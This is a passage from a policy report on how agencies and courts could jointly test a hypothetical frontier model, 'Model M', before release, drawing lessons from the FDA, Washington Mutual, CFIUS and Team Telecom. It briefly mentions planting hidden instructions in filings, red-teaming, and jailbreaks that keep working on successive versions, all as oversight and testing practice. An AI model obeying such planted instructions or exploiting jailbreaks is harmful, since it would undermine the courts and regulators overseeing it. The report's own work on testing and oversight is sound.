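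A 24-member task force led by appeals judge Sidney Thomas has identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations. It may present further work within the next year. Thomas also gave examples of useful AI applications that are far removed from deciding cases. In the Ninth Circuit, where people without lawyers filed 49% of last year's appeals, AI turns handwritten filings into readable text. Three appeals courts use it to check whether filings meet their procedural and technical rules.

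State courts set their own policies on AI use. New York's interim policy, in force since October 2025, covers all judges and court staff and applies to personal devices they use for work, according to CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*.

The known errors in both countries are weak evidence of how often AI misleads a court. Anyone can expose an invented case by looking it up, but that check won't catch a draft that cites real cases and gets the facts wrong. As models improve, errors of this second kind probably make up a larger share of those that remain.

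### The stalled rule on AI evidence

American judges have also tried to regulate AI output that a party offers as evidence. Suppose a prosecutor wants to use Model M's analysis of a suspect's phone records. If an expert relied on the analysis, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 would require the judge to check that the method was reliable. If the analysis were presented by a technician who only ran the model, Rule 702 would not clearly apply. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same tests to AI evidence offered without an expert.

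Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafted the rule, describes mixed public comments in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Some commenters thought there was no problem yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. In May, the committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence, require notice to the other side, and require an expert in all but exceptional circumstances, but did not recommend adopting it.

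Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule's earliest possible date more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, and by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

Even if adopted, Rule 707 would not govern a judge who used Model M to draft a ruling. It could still affect the inspector, because some commenters wanted courts to accept unbiased validation tests in place of an expert. A party might then offer the inspector's report as proof that Model M is reliable. The redraft would make this difficult, because the party would also have to show that the AI applied its methods reliably to the facts of the case, which a general test score cannot show.

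### Who should test Model M for the courts

The model's inspector could test legal tasks along with everything else. This would be convenient for Model M, since the inspector already has access and could run mock case files in the same 30 days. It could count invented citations, change a party's nationality to see whether the outcome changes, and plant hidden instructions in a filing. A non-lawyer can score the results of all these tests.

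Grading the model's legal reasoning is harder for an executive agency. In a difficult case the right answer is whatever the courts eventually decide, so an agency that graded Model M's rulings would be taking a position on the law, perhaps in disputes like those the government is fighting. The agency also can't learn from mock case files how many mistakes real judges would catch. It may also lack legal expertise, since CAISI, for example, does not focus on law.

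The judiciary could instead have its own examiner. This protects independence best, and it allows a test that no outside agency could comfortably run. The examiner could give volunteer judges drafts from Model M with planted errors and measure the share they caught, which fell from 90% to 50% in the earlier example. The courts also have more time than the inspector, because they can delay using Model M after its public release.

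But existing judicial bodies are not set up for this work. The American task force makes recommendations, and New York's advisory committee has produced policies and ethical frameworks, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Advisory Committee on AI and the Courts Issues Inaugural Annual Report* (2026). Testing a frontier model takes engineers, computing power and a developer willing to cooperate. A large court system can refuse to buy Model M unless it gets access, but a small one has little bargaining power. It is also awkward for judges to examine other judges, especially if they keep the results to themselves.

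In the most promising arrangement, the model inspector would supply test results and the judiciary would decide how courts may use the model. Judges would write mock cases for Model M and mark its legal answers. The inspector would run the cases, test for invented citations and hidden instructions, and report the results to the judiciary. The judiciary would then try the tool with volunteer judges and decide what to allow, perhaps permitting summaries of evidence but not drafts of the reasoning. This fits Article 74(8) well, since nobody outside the courts would examine a judge's decisions. In England, UK AISI could run the tests if the developer agreed. The Ministry of Justice should neither mark the answers nor make the decision, because it supplies court software.

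This division of work has weaknesses. The inspector's results apply to one version of Model M, but the court's tool may add a legal database and its own instructions, so the courts would have to test the finished tool and retest it after each update. A court with a long backlog may also treat a decent score as permission to use the model for everything. The judiciary should therefore set the permitted tasks in writing before any judge uses Model M.

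The courts should also keep a record of which rulings Model M helped to draft. If a later test showed that the model had been misreading a statute, the courts could find the affected cases and tell the parties. The judiciary could hold this record itself, so no government agency would need to see it.

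## One lead agency

The courts can decide how judges use Model M, but another body has to inspect it for risks involving hacking, dangerous biology and leaked data. The simplest arrangement is to give the job to one lead agency, which alone decides which version of the model to request, which tests to run first, how seriously to take a specialist's warning and whether the results are bad enough to act on. The other agencies keep their legal powers. If a cybersecurity agency led the inspection of Model M, for instance, only the data protection authority could order the developer to erase personal data.

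The choice of lead agency matters because an agency tends to look hardest for the risks it already understands. American medical regulators have had a rule for this kind of choice since the early 1990s.

### The FDA's rule for mixed products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate centres for drugs, medical devices and biological products such as vaccines. Some products fall under more than one centre. One example is a drug-coated stent, a small tube that holds an artery open and is coated with a drug that stops the artery from narrowing again. The law requires the FDA to choose a lead centre for each such product based on its "primary mode of action". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Product Jurisdiction* (2021) defines this as the single mode of action expected to contribute most to the product's overall intended therapeutic effects. A drug-coated stent works mainly by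 holding the artery open, so the device centre leads.

Sometimes it is unclear which action matters most. The Federal Register (2005) notice that adopted the definition mentions products that work in two quite separate ways, with neither way less important. In such cases, the FDA chooses the centre that already regulates combination products raising similar questions of safety and effectiveness. If there are none, it chooses the centre with the most expertise in the new product's most significant questions. The lead centre may still consult the others, and the FDA may sometimes require separate applications, according to eCFR's *Designated agency component*, the government's online text of the rule.

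The procedure has four steps:

1. The company files a request of no more than 15 pages, describing the product and recommending a lead centre.
2. Within five working days, the FDA's Office of Combination Products checks whether the request is complete and returns it if anything is missing.
3. Within 60 days of the filing date, the office names the lead centre. If it misses this deadline, the company's recommendation takes effect.
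4. A company that disagrees has 15 days to ask the office to reconsider, and the office has 15 days to reply.

The office can later change the lead without the company's consent, but only to protect public health or for another compelling reason, and it must give 30 days' notice.

The penalty for missing the deadline seems to work. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2024 lists 11 decisions, all made within 60 days. Companies can also ask the office for an informal opinion, but there is no penalty if that is late. FDA Law Blog's *The RFD Process* (2025) gives figures for fiscal year 2023 that imply the office answered only about 25 of 59 informal requests within 60 days, although it made all eight formal decisions on time. The formal record is less impressive than it looks, however, because the office has a good deal of control over its own deadline. The 60 days start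 only when a request is filed, and the office found 34 of the 48 requests in 2024 too incomplete to file. The decisions it made that year took 59 days on average.

Companies care whether the FDA classifies a product as a drug or a device because the rules are very different. Most companies that ask for an informal opinion want their product treated as a device, according to FDA Law Blog, but in 2023 the FDA provisionally assigned 23 of 31 combination products to its drug centre. A federal court twice threw out the FDA's decision to classify a skin wash as a drug.

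### Trying the rule on Model M

The FDA's rule depends on what a product is for. Model M's developer intends it to help with almost anything, and presumably never intended it to break into networks or reveal addresses. If the rule were applied literally, Model M's main action would be something like answering questions, which no agency regulates.

If a government chose the lead agency by the model's main danger, the choice would depend on how it measured danger. Leaked addresses may be the most frequent problem, help with a pathogen could kill the most people, and the evidence of danger may be strongest for hacking, so the three measures point to three different agencies. The government would also need some of the inspection's results before it could choose the inspector, because the inspection is supposed to find out how large each danger is. An update to the model could then change the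 ranking of dangers.

The FDA's two fallback rules work somewhat better. The first picks the agency that handled similar products, so Model M would go to whoever inspected the last frontier model. This is quick and predictable, but it can preserve an early choice for too long. An agency chosen because the models of 2026 were good at hacking might still have the job when biology had become the greater worry. The second rule picks the agency with the most expertise in the most significant question, which requires only a rough ranking of the questions. For Model M, a government in a hurry could reasonably pick the cybersecurity agency, since the developer's own tests already show that the model finds unknown flaws.

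Even then, somebody would need the authority to choose. The FDA's three centres belong to one agency, and a single office assigns products among them, but the US bodies with relevant skills for Model M are spread across several departments. The FDA's timetable would not fit either, because it allows 60 days, twice the time Model M has before release. Its penalty for lateness would be dangerous here, because it could let a developer choose its own inspector, and the developer would have a strong reason to choose a lenient one.

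The separation between assigning a lead centre and reviewing products is worth copying. The Office of Combination Products chooses the lead and coordinates the work but leaves the main reviews to the centres, so it has less reason to favour one of them. It also tracks consultations between centres. The FDA counted 1,162 consulting reviews in fiscal year 2024, when it received 645 original applications for combination products. A lead centre can therefore make the decision and still get a lot of help from the others.

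### What Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA

The American order of 2 June 2026 covers one kind of risk, cyber, and names the officials responsible. It contains no general rule for choosing a lead agency. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop the classified benchmark and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". They had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science and technology adviser and the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, and coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate".

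The NSA's director then makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (who advises the president on cybersecurity), the science adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War. The Treasury and Commerce are not in this second group. CAISI can therefore contribute to the benchmark's design through Commerce, but it has no guaranteed say when the director applies the benchmark to Model M. Uren does, though, credit CAISI with a head start in building the expertise and infrastructure to test models.

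The order is slightly ambiguous about what the director decides. It tells the three agencies to determine the threshold, and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director. That phrase could mean setting the threshold, judging whether a particular model passes it, or both. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien take it to mean judging particular models. This is the more natural reading, because the order has already told the three agencies to set the threshold together.

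Under the same section's voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model still under development would count as covered. The government gets access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property. The developer can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners, so that organisations running critical infrastructure can find their own weaknesses first. A separate part of the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Whether Model M is covered therefore affects who can use it for defence as well as who inspects it.

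Section 3 bars mandatory licensing, so Model M's developer could legally refuse to take part. But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become the expected standard, so refusing would be uncomfortable if all the developer's main competitors had agreed.

Oddly, the cyber threshold also affects how the government can test a model for other risks. If Model M passes it, the developer can give access to "the Federal Government", and section 3 doesn't limit the tests to hacking. The NSA could invite government biologists to take part if the terms of access allowed it. If a model were just as good at biology but fell slightly short of the cyber threshold, the biologists would have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements. In Rosen and O'Brien's collection, Theo Bearman recommends that the threshold also take account of chemical, biological, radiological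 and nuclear abilities, and of a model's ability to speed up AI research by itself.

O'Brien raises a separate problem with models that companies use internally. Developers often use their most capable models this way long before release, and may never release some of them. The order counts its access period back from the release to trusted partners, so a model with no planned release has no obvious date for inspection. The developer could still ask the NSA to assess it, but would have little reason to.

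### The case for one lead, and the objections

A single lead saves time, which matters when there are only 30 days. Model M's developer would negotiate one security agreement, answer one set of questions and perhaps provide only one copy of the version without safeguards. The lead could also settle the order of the tests without calling a meeting.

Expertise is another advantage. The NSA's staff know from their own work how skilled attackers behave, and a general AI office would find it hard to match that knowledge by hiring a few specialists. An existing agency also has secure buildings and people with clearances, so the order could set a 60-day deadline, which would be far too short for creating a new institution.

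Having one lead agency also makes it clearer whom to blame. After the Fable 5 order, the head of the export-control bureau told Congress that someone else handled assessment. An agency responsible for both the tests and the decision could not say that. The executive order only partly achieves this accountability, because the NSA's director cannot stop a release.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. An error in the benchmark could therefore go unnoticed. Regulators commonly do both jobs, as the FDA does, but the FDA publishes its rules, and courts can overturn its decisions, as the maker of the skin wash found. The NSA's criteria are classified, and Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models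 qualify. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

A developer that disliked being covered could complain or withdraw from the scheme. The more worrying error is for the NSA to leave out a dangerous model, because its developer would have no reason to complain and few outsiders would know. An independent check is most valuable for catching this error.

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. Government agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation accepts that adding an assessor would take time and money, but argues that this is manageable because these centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. They also don't depend on AI developers for funding,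 but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would probably catch honest mistakes in the benchmark but be less able to resist pressure from the agency that wrote it.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. Publishing these criteria seems easier to defend than publishing the benchmark, because a hospital could learn what security it needed to qualify for early access without anyone revealing how the NSA measures a model's hacking ability.

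A more basic objection is that no agency knows enough to lead on everything. Uren, writing in Lawfare about two weeks before the order, argued that the intelligence agencies should help to assess models but should not own the whole process, because AI's effects are too wide-ranging. The FDA's record supports the reply that a lead agency can consult others on what it doesn't know, but the FDA has an office whose legal duties include coordinating reviews between centres. Section 3 only requires the agencies to coordinate with others as appropriate, so the NSA could decide not to consult biologists about Model M, and nobody would have to review that decision. Uren's argument is therefore strong against extending the NSA's lead to biology or privacy, but much weaker against its lead on cyber.

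The think tank CSIS has a different complaint, about which agencies got which jobs. Its *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* notes that the Treasury leads the clearinghouse for software flaws, while the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Cyber Director, which have much of the government's cyber expertise, are only consulted. This is true of the clearinghouse, but the NSA and CISA share the lead on the benchmark with the Treasury. CSIS suggests that one reason for choosing the Treasury is the need to protect banks. The Treasury secretary had also been actively discussing the threat with industry. Choosing the Treasury may help get banks to install patches quickly, but it will have to borrow most of the expertise needed to check the patches.

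CSIS also worries that the White House chief of staff has a role in designating covered models, which would put politics ahead of technical skill. The text only partly supports this. The agencies must consult the chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director, on the benchmark and the voluntary framework, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult the chief of staff on the determination.

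Money may be a bigger problem than any of these roles. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and does not make clear what resources the benchmarking needs. The Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. A single lead agency means fewer places to protect, but a break-in there would reveal much more.

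### How the lead supervisor failed at Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual was a savings bank in Seattle with about $307 billion in assets. Its collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), part of the Treasury, was its lead supervisor. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays insured depositors when a bank fails, had a secondary role. The internal watchdogs of the Treasury and the FDIC, their Offices of Inspector General, later investigated together. Their *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) describes in unusual detail what the OTS and the FDIC told each other.

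In 2005 the bank moved from ordinary mortgages towards riskier loans. Many borrowers could pay less than the interest they owed each month, and many could state their income without proving it. OTS examiners noticed the problems, and they increased the time they spent on examinations from 17,825 hours for the one that began in 2003 to more than 31,000 for each of the two that began in 2007. Yet from 2001 to 2007 the OTS gave the bank an overall rating of 2, or "fundamentally sound", on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Examiners later said it would have been difficult to lower the bank's loan-quality rating while the bank was making money and borrowers were paying.

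The FDIC had one examiner assigned to the bank. Before sending more, a 2002 agreement between the agencies required the FDIC to ask the OTS in writing and show that the bank posed a heightened risk or was seriously deteriorating. Heightened risk meant a rating of 3 or worse, or too little capital. The OTS gave the rating and also judged the request. The inspectors general called this logic circular, because the FDIC had to show a high risk to get access but needed access to assess the risk.

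The FDIC asked every year from 2005 to 2008 to send extra examiners to the bank. In 2005 the OTS agreed but kept them away from an affiliate that made subprime loans (loans to people with poor credit). In September 2006 the OTS refused, partly because the FDIC had not disagreed with the OTS's earlier findings. Officials in Washington took up the dispute, and about two months later the OTS let the FDIC's assigned examiner work at the bank, but only while OTS examiners were there. In 2007 the OTS allowed the extra examiners but would not let them read the home loan files. The FDIC wanted those files because it doubted that the OTS had reviewed them well enough to understand the risk.

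The FDIC did not foresee the failure either. It accepted the rating of 2 until 2008 because the risky loans had not yet produced large losses. It had recorded growing risk at the bank since 2004, but under the rules the bank's insurance premiums depended mainly on its capital and the OTS's rating. The bank paid no premiums from 2003 to 2006.

The OTS lowered the bank's rating to 3 in February 2008, after the bank suffered heavy losses. The FDIC came to think that the bank needed another $5 billion in capital and deserved a 4, which would normally lead to formal enforcement. The table shows how long the agencies took to settle their disagreement.

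| Date in 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An email gives the first sign that the FDIC disagrees with a rating of 3 |
| 11 August | The FDIC sends the OTS its written case for a 4 |
| 28 August | Regional officials discuss the rating and still disagree |
| 8 September | The FDIC goes to OTS headquarters, which insists on finishing the regional procedure first |
| 10 September | The FDIC decides to tell the bank's new chief executive directly |
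| 16 September | Both agencies present their cases to the FDIC's board |
| 18 September | The OTS agrees to a 4 |
| 25 September | The OTS closes the bank |

The disagreement lasted 133 days, and the new rating came a week before the bank failed. By then depositors were withdrawing money quickly, taking out $16.7 billion in the eight days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. JPMorgan Chase bought Washington Mutual for $1.89 billion, and the deposit insurance fund lost nothing. The FDIC estimated that without a buyer, the failure would have cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty the fund.

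The FDIC could also take enforcement action itself, but it first had to send the OTS a formal recommendation, wait up to 60 days, and then ask its own board to act. The head of the OTS sat on that board. If the FDIC had sent a formal recommendation with its written case on 11 August, the 60 days would have ended on 10 October, about two weeks after the bank closed. A faster route for emergencies also needed the board's agreement. FDIC officials said it had seemed easier to persuade the OTS to change the rating.

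In an opening statement published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Senator Carl Levin said that the OTS had at times acted "like a WaMu guard dog, trying to keep the FDIC at bay". The inspectors general thought that the OTS should have acted sooner and more forcefully, but called it speculative to conclude that this would have saved the bank. They also noted that the OTS wanted to keep the bank in business, while the FDIC wanted to resolve its problems early, before it lost more value. The Los Angeles Times article *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* reported that the investigators criticised the FDIC too, and that a reform bill in Congress would eliminate the OTS. Congress passed the bill that July.

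The strongest lesson for Model M is that experts may need access to a model before they can show that it is dangerous. If the cybersecurity agency led and let biologists test the model only after they had shown it was biologically dangerous, the biologists would be in the FDIC's position, needing the tests to make their case. The inspectors general recommended that the FDIC have enough access to judge the risk for itself, without first proving that a large bank was in trouble. A government could give Model M's biologists the same right before the inspection begins. It could also adopt the OTS's policy that when the OTS and the FDIC disagreed about how much to examine, they should choose the broader option, though the OTS did not always follow this policy at Washington Mutual.

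### Signs that a lead agency is failing

A lead agency can look busy and competent for years while it is failing, so a legislature or auditor needs a better measure than the number of tests it runs. One bad sign is that the agency keeps finding the same problems without changing its verdict. The OTS recorded 545 findings at Washington Mutual between 2003 and 2008, and at least 18% of its most serious criticisms from 2003 to 2006 were repeats. If the same jailbreak worked on three successive versions of Model M and the lead agency passed all three, someone should ask what would make the agency fail a version.

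Letting the company control the repairs is also worrying. The OTS relied largely on the bank's own computer system to track whether the bank had fixed its problems. When the OTS demanded a formal resolution from the bank's board in March 2008, a bank employee drafted it. Two regional OTS managers objected that it required no specific corrections, but their director approved it. For Model M, the lead agency should keep its own list of faults and repeat the relevant tests after each repair, instead of accepting the developer's word that a new classifier has solved the problem.

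The lead may also treat a lack of harm so far as proof of safety, as the OTS did while borrowers were still repaying their loans. A frontier model can have a dangerous ability for months before anyone uses it in a serious attack. If the lead gives the absence of known incidents more prominence than the test results in its report on Model M, it is probably making the same mistake.

An inspector's dependence on the company it inspects is harder to see. Washington Mutual provided 12% to 15% of the OTS's fee income, which gave the OTS a reason to keep the bank happy. The NSA does not depend on fees from AI developers, but under a voluntary scheme it needs their goodwill to see the next model. An auditor with the right clearances could check whether the NSA has ever given a major developer very unwelcome news, and whether that developer then submitted another model.

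The agencies the lead is supposed to consult are likely to notice trouble first. An auditor should interview them separately and ask when they got access to Model M, what they requested but did not receive, and whether their advice changed any test. If the biologists first saw the model on day 25 of 30, the lead left them almost no time to find anything.

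## A joint panel of agencies

A joint panel gives every agency a place in the inspection from the start, so none should have to ask another for access, as the FDIC had to at Washington Mutual. But no member can give the others orders, so the panel may be slow or fail to reach a decision.

The agencies on a joint panel may test a model together, make decisions together or only exchange views. A government should choose which kind of panel it wants for Model M, because a panel with excellent testers may have no way to act on their findings.

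### Testing together

The TRAINS Taskforce is the main American example of a panel that tests AI models. CAISI announced it on 20 November 2024 and has chaired it since. The founding members were the Energy Department laboratories, the NIH, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), and the Defense Department (including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office). By May 2026, participants came from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST, which did not name the new ones.

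The taskforce covers far more than the hacking abilities that Executive Order 14409 addresses. Its subjects include nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. It could therefore test Model M's exploits and its laboratory answers. But none of the founding members enforces privacy law, so the taskforce would probably give little attention to the leaked addresses.

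Each member lends the taskforce specialists and equipment. The members' joint work includes assessing national security risks and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. NIST has not published a list of who tests what, but presumably the NSA and CISA concentrate on hacking and the Energy Department's laboratories on weapons.

Little is publicly known about the results. NIST's announcement, updated in May 2026, does not describe any completed tests or name any models. Much of this work is probably classified, so the lack of published results is only weak evidence that the taskforce has done nothing. But outsiders cannot tell whether TRAINS has ever changed a company's plans, and the growth in its membership shows only that more agencies wanted to take part.

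The taskforce also has no power to stop a release. If it found that Model M could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, its members would have to persuade another part of the government to act. Mehta (2026) addresses this problem in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* by proposing a warning system for models that companies use internally. A coordinator would sort reports by severity and send each one to a working group on cyber, biology and chemistry, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would have agreed beforehand how to respond, for example by isolating a network or withdrawing access to the model. Mehta suggests the Bureau of Industry and Security and CAISI as coordinators in the United States, but acknowledges that neither can currently force companies to report.

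A joint panel would suit Model M well. The biologists are busiest during the last days of the inspection, which is a bad time to start looking for an official willing to speak with them.

### Deciding together

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American companies for risks to national security. The Treasury secretary chairs the committee, which also includes the heads of several other departments. For each case, the Treasury usually chooses another agency with relevant expertise to co-lead the review. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, provides an analysis of the threat.

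By law, CFIUS has 45 days for its first review. If it still has concerns, it can investigate for another 45 days, plus 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. It can clear the deal or agree on conditions with the companies. If its members cannot agree, they must send the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide. The law firm Linklaters notes that CFIUS works very hard to reach a consensus because of this rule.

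The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a panel of nine agencies, failed to agree on the Japanese company Nippon Steel's $14.9 billion bid for U.S. Steel, announced in December 2023. Companies can restart the review period by withdrawing a filing and submitting it again. Nippon Steel did this in September 2024, which moved the deadline to 23 December. By mid-December, it had attended many meetings and made three revised proposals, The Japan Times (2024) reported. The Treasury then told both companies that the agencies were struggling to agree, according to Reuters' *US foreign investment panel split on Nippon-US Steel deal* (2024).

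On the day of the deadline, CFIUS sent the case to President Biden without a consensus. It said the purchase could reduce American steel production, according to a Washington Post report cited by Reuters. Biden already opposed the deal (Khalil, 2024). The companies made another offer on 30 December, but by then CFIUS had finished its work. Biden blocked the purchase in early January, fulfilling a campaign pledge, according to Thompson Hine's *Biden Blocks the Proposed Sale of U.S. Steel to Japanese-Based Nippon Steel* (2025). President Trump ordered a new review and allowed the deal in June 2025, on conditions that gave the US government a say in some of the company's decisions.

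The procedure worked in the sense that CFIUS did not keep the companies waiting indefinitely once its members disagreed. But the decision went to someone who had already taken a position on the deal during an election campaign. The agencies also had to judge how much steel production the country needs and whether a Japanese owner's promises would protect it. Unlike a dispute over a test result, either question might have remained unsettled even with more evidence.

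The same could happen with Model M. Suppose the testers all agree that it breaks into a well-defended network in 30% of attempts. The cybersecurity agency might think that too dangerous to release, while the economics ministry thinks defenders need the model as soon as possible. Running the test again would not resolve their disagreement. A panel that makes the decision should therefore agree on what result would be unacceptable before it sees any results.

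CFIUS's separate threat analysis is also worth copying. The testers can find out what Model M can do, but they may not know which criminal groups or governments are likely to use it for an attack. An intelligence agency could write the threat analysis during the tests.

### Only talking

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the Information Commissioner's Office, the Competition and Markets Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority. The first three created it in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined as a full member in 2021. The forum itself has no legal powers, and each member still enforces its own laws.

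Some of its work has been on AI. In 2022 it published a discussion paper on how regulators might audit algorithms. In April 2024 it opened a one-year pilot called the AI and Digital Hub, which gave companies a single informal answer to questions that concerned more than one of the regulators. This is useful to a small company that would otherwise have to write to four regulators and reconcile their replies.

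A forum like this could help with Model M. Its members could agree on common questions about training data, so the developer would have to answer them only once. But the forum would do little about software exploits or pathogens, because none of its members specialises in testing for them. UK AISI does, but it is not a member. Such a forum is easy to set up because it has no power over its members' decisions. An independent regulator can join without giving up any control, and a government does not need to pass a law.

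### Team Telecom, before and after it had deadlines

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses international phone and internet services and undersea cables in the United States. When an applicant has foreign owners, the FCC often asks security agencies for advice. For years this advice came from Team Telecom, an informal group of officials from the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments.

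The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in June 2020 that Team Telecom had worked without a statute or formal deadlines. Team Telecom's review of China Mobile, a carrier owned by the Chinese state, had taken an exceptional seven years. According to LexBlog, it took 250 days on average to clear an application, three or four times as long as applications that did not need its review.

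The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13913* (April 2020) turned the group into a formal committee. A former Justice Department official, who later wrote Morgan Lewis' *How Team Telecom Can Conduct Faster Reviews in No-Risk Cases* (2023), helped to draft the order and modelled it largely on CFIUS. The attorney general chairs the committee, and the secretaries of defence and homeland security are the other permanent members. Eleven named officials, including the secretaries of state, commerce and the Treasury, serve as advisers. The committee makes recommendations to the FCC, which decides.

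The order set the following time limits for applications.

| Step | Time limit | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis by the Director of National Intelligence | 30 days | The chair finds the applicant's answers complete or requests the analysis, whichever comes first |
| Initial review | 120 days | The chair finds the applicant's answers complete |
| Secondary assessment, for harder cases | 90 days | The committee decides that standard conditions would not deal with the risk |
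| Advisers' response to a proposed refusal or unusual conditions | 21 days | The chair notifies them |

A review can still take longer than the old average of 250 days. The initial review and the secondary assessment add up to 210 days, but the 120 days for the initial review start only when the chair is satisfied with the applicant's answers, and the order sets no limit on how long that can take. If the questions took 60 days, a case could last 180 days with only an initial review and 270 with both stages. The committee can also extend either stage if the applicant fails to answer further questions. The law firm HWG (2020) warned within weeks of the order that the deadlines had enough loopholes to limit their effect.

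HWG had a point, since sending an application to the committee and getting its first questions back often took weeks or months, according to the National Law Review. In October 2021, the FCC tried to shorten this stage by adopting standard questions that companies would answer when they applied. *Standard Team Telecom Questions Take Effect, Completing FCC’s Modernization Effort* (2024) explains that the questions took effect only on 23 August 2024, nearly three years later, because they needed approval under a law meant to reduce paperwork.

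Even then, the 120-day review period did not start at once. The FCC referred T-Mobile's purchase of wireless assets from UScellular to the committee in November 2024. Communications Daily's *Team Telecom Starts Reviewing T-Mobile/UScellular* (2024) reported that the committee told the FCC in early December that it had begun its review, but that the 120 days would start only when the chair found the companies' first answers complete.

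The record on undersea cables looks worse. TIA, an industry association, complains in *Modernizing Subsea Cable Oversight* that licensing times grew over a five-year period from about nine months to well over three years in some cases. These figures cover the whole licensing process, and the longest waits are extreme cases, so they cannot show how much of the delay came from Team Telecom. They do show that a formal committee with deadlines did not guarantee a quick licence.

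The FCC has since begun to send fewer cases to the committee. In June, it adopted rules that presumptively exempt cable applicants from referral if they have operated without incident, certify that they meet high security standards and accept continued monitoring (FCC, 2026). *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (FCC, 2026), a draft of these rules, listed ten standards, including incident reporting and a ban on connections to cables controlled by foreign adversaries.

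The order probably made simple cases more predictable. A Morgan Lewis article called the new timetable a significant improvement, though still longer than CFIUS's. The article is by someone who helped to write the order, but it also criticises the committee's speed. Oriishi (2024), who studied more than 4,000 licence applications going back to 2001, calls the US government's gain from making the group formal "ambiguous". Besides aiming for speed, the order set out how the committee could review existing licences and recommend that the FCC revoke them.

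The inspection period for Model M should start when the developer offers access, and only the developer's own delay should pause it. If the chair could wait to start it until the file seemed complete, the 30 days before release might run out first. Exempting trusted developers would be riskier than exempting trusted cable companies. A cable company's good record is decent evidence about its next cable, but a developer's last model may have been safe only because it was less capable.

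The idea of standard conditions is more useful. Team Telecom's members and advisers agree on a set of safeguards in advance, and the committee can close a case without a secondary assessment if those safeguards are enough. A panel for Model M could prepare similar conditions, such as a tested classifier for questions about pathogens and a first release limited to companies that defend networks. The panel would then have to negotiate only unusual conditions.

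### What the agencies should put in writing

Executive Order 13913 gave the committee's members 90 days to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Director of National Intelligence. The memorandum had to list the questions for applicants, define the standard conditions and explain how the committee would choose a lead member for each task. A lead member must keep the others fully informed and consult them before taking any important step.

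*Government Performance Management* (2023) is a more general guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. It recommends eight practices: agree on the outcome; make people accountable for it; bridge differences between agencies' cultures; choose a leader and keep the leadership stable; define everyone's role; include all relevant participants; pool staff, money and information; and put agreements in writing and update them.

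GAO found agencies that had neglected some of these, even ones that sound obvious. In 2020, officials at six agencies that worked with the State Department on cyber diplomacy did not know that the department was planning a new cyber bureau. An office cleaning up nuclear waste at 16 sites had no common definition of "research and development", so the sites interpreted the term differently and the office could not be sure that their reports were comparable. Agencies promoting alternatives to radioactive materials that could be used in a dirty bomb had no shared goals or measures of progress.

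The second example is especially relevant to Model M. One agency might count an exploit as a success if the model found the flaw, while another might require the model to break in and steal a file. Their different scores would make them appear to disagree about the model even if they had seen the same behaviour.

GAO also describes a good division of work used by three departments that had to implement a job training law together. Their political leaders gave overall guidance, a committee of career officials tracked deadlines, and nine working groups did the detailed work. That structure is too elaborate for a 30-day inspection, but it would help to separate the people who guide the work from those who do it, so that a minister does not have to approve each biology question.

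According to GAO, a single leader speeds up decisions and makes it clear who is accountable, while shared leadership makes the agencies more committed to the work. A panel inspecting Model M would get some of both benefits if a chair ran the schedule and specialists controlled their own tests.

GAO based its advice on academic research, interviews with nine specialists and six experienced senior officials, and an analysis of 58 of its own reports. These sources are good evidence of what experienced people find useful, but they do not measure how much a written agreement improves results. Agencies that already work well together may also be more likely to write one.

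A bad agreement can also get in the way, as the FDIC's agreement with the OTS did at Washington Mutual.

### A draft agreement for Model M

The following draft assumes a panel of four bodies: a testing centre, a cybersecurity agency, a government biology laboratory and a data protection authority.

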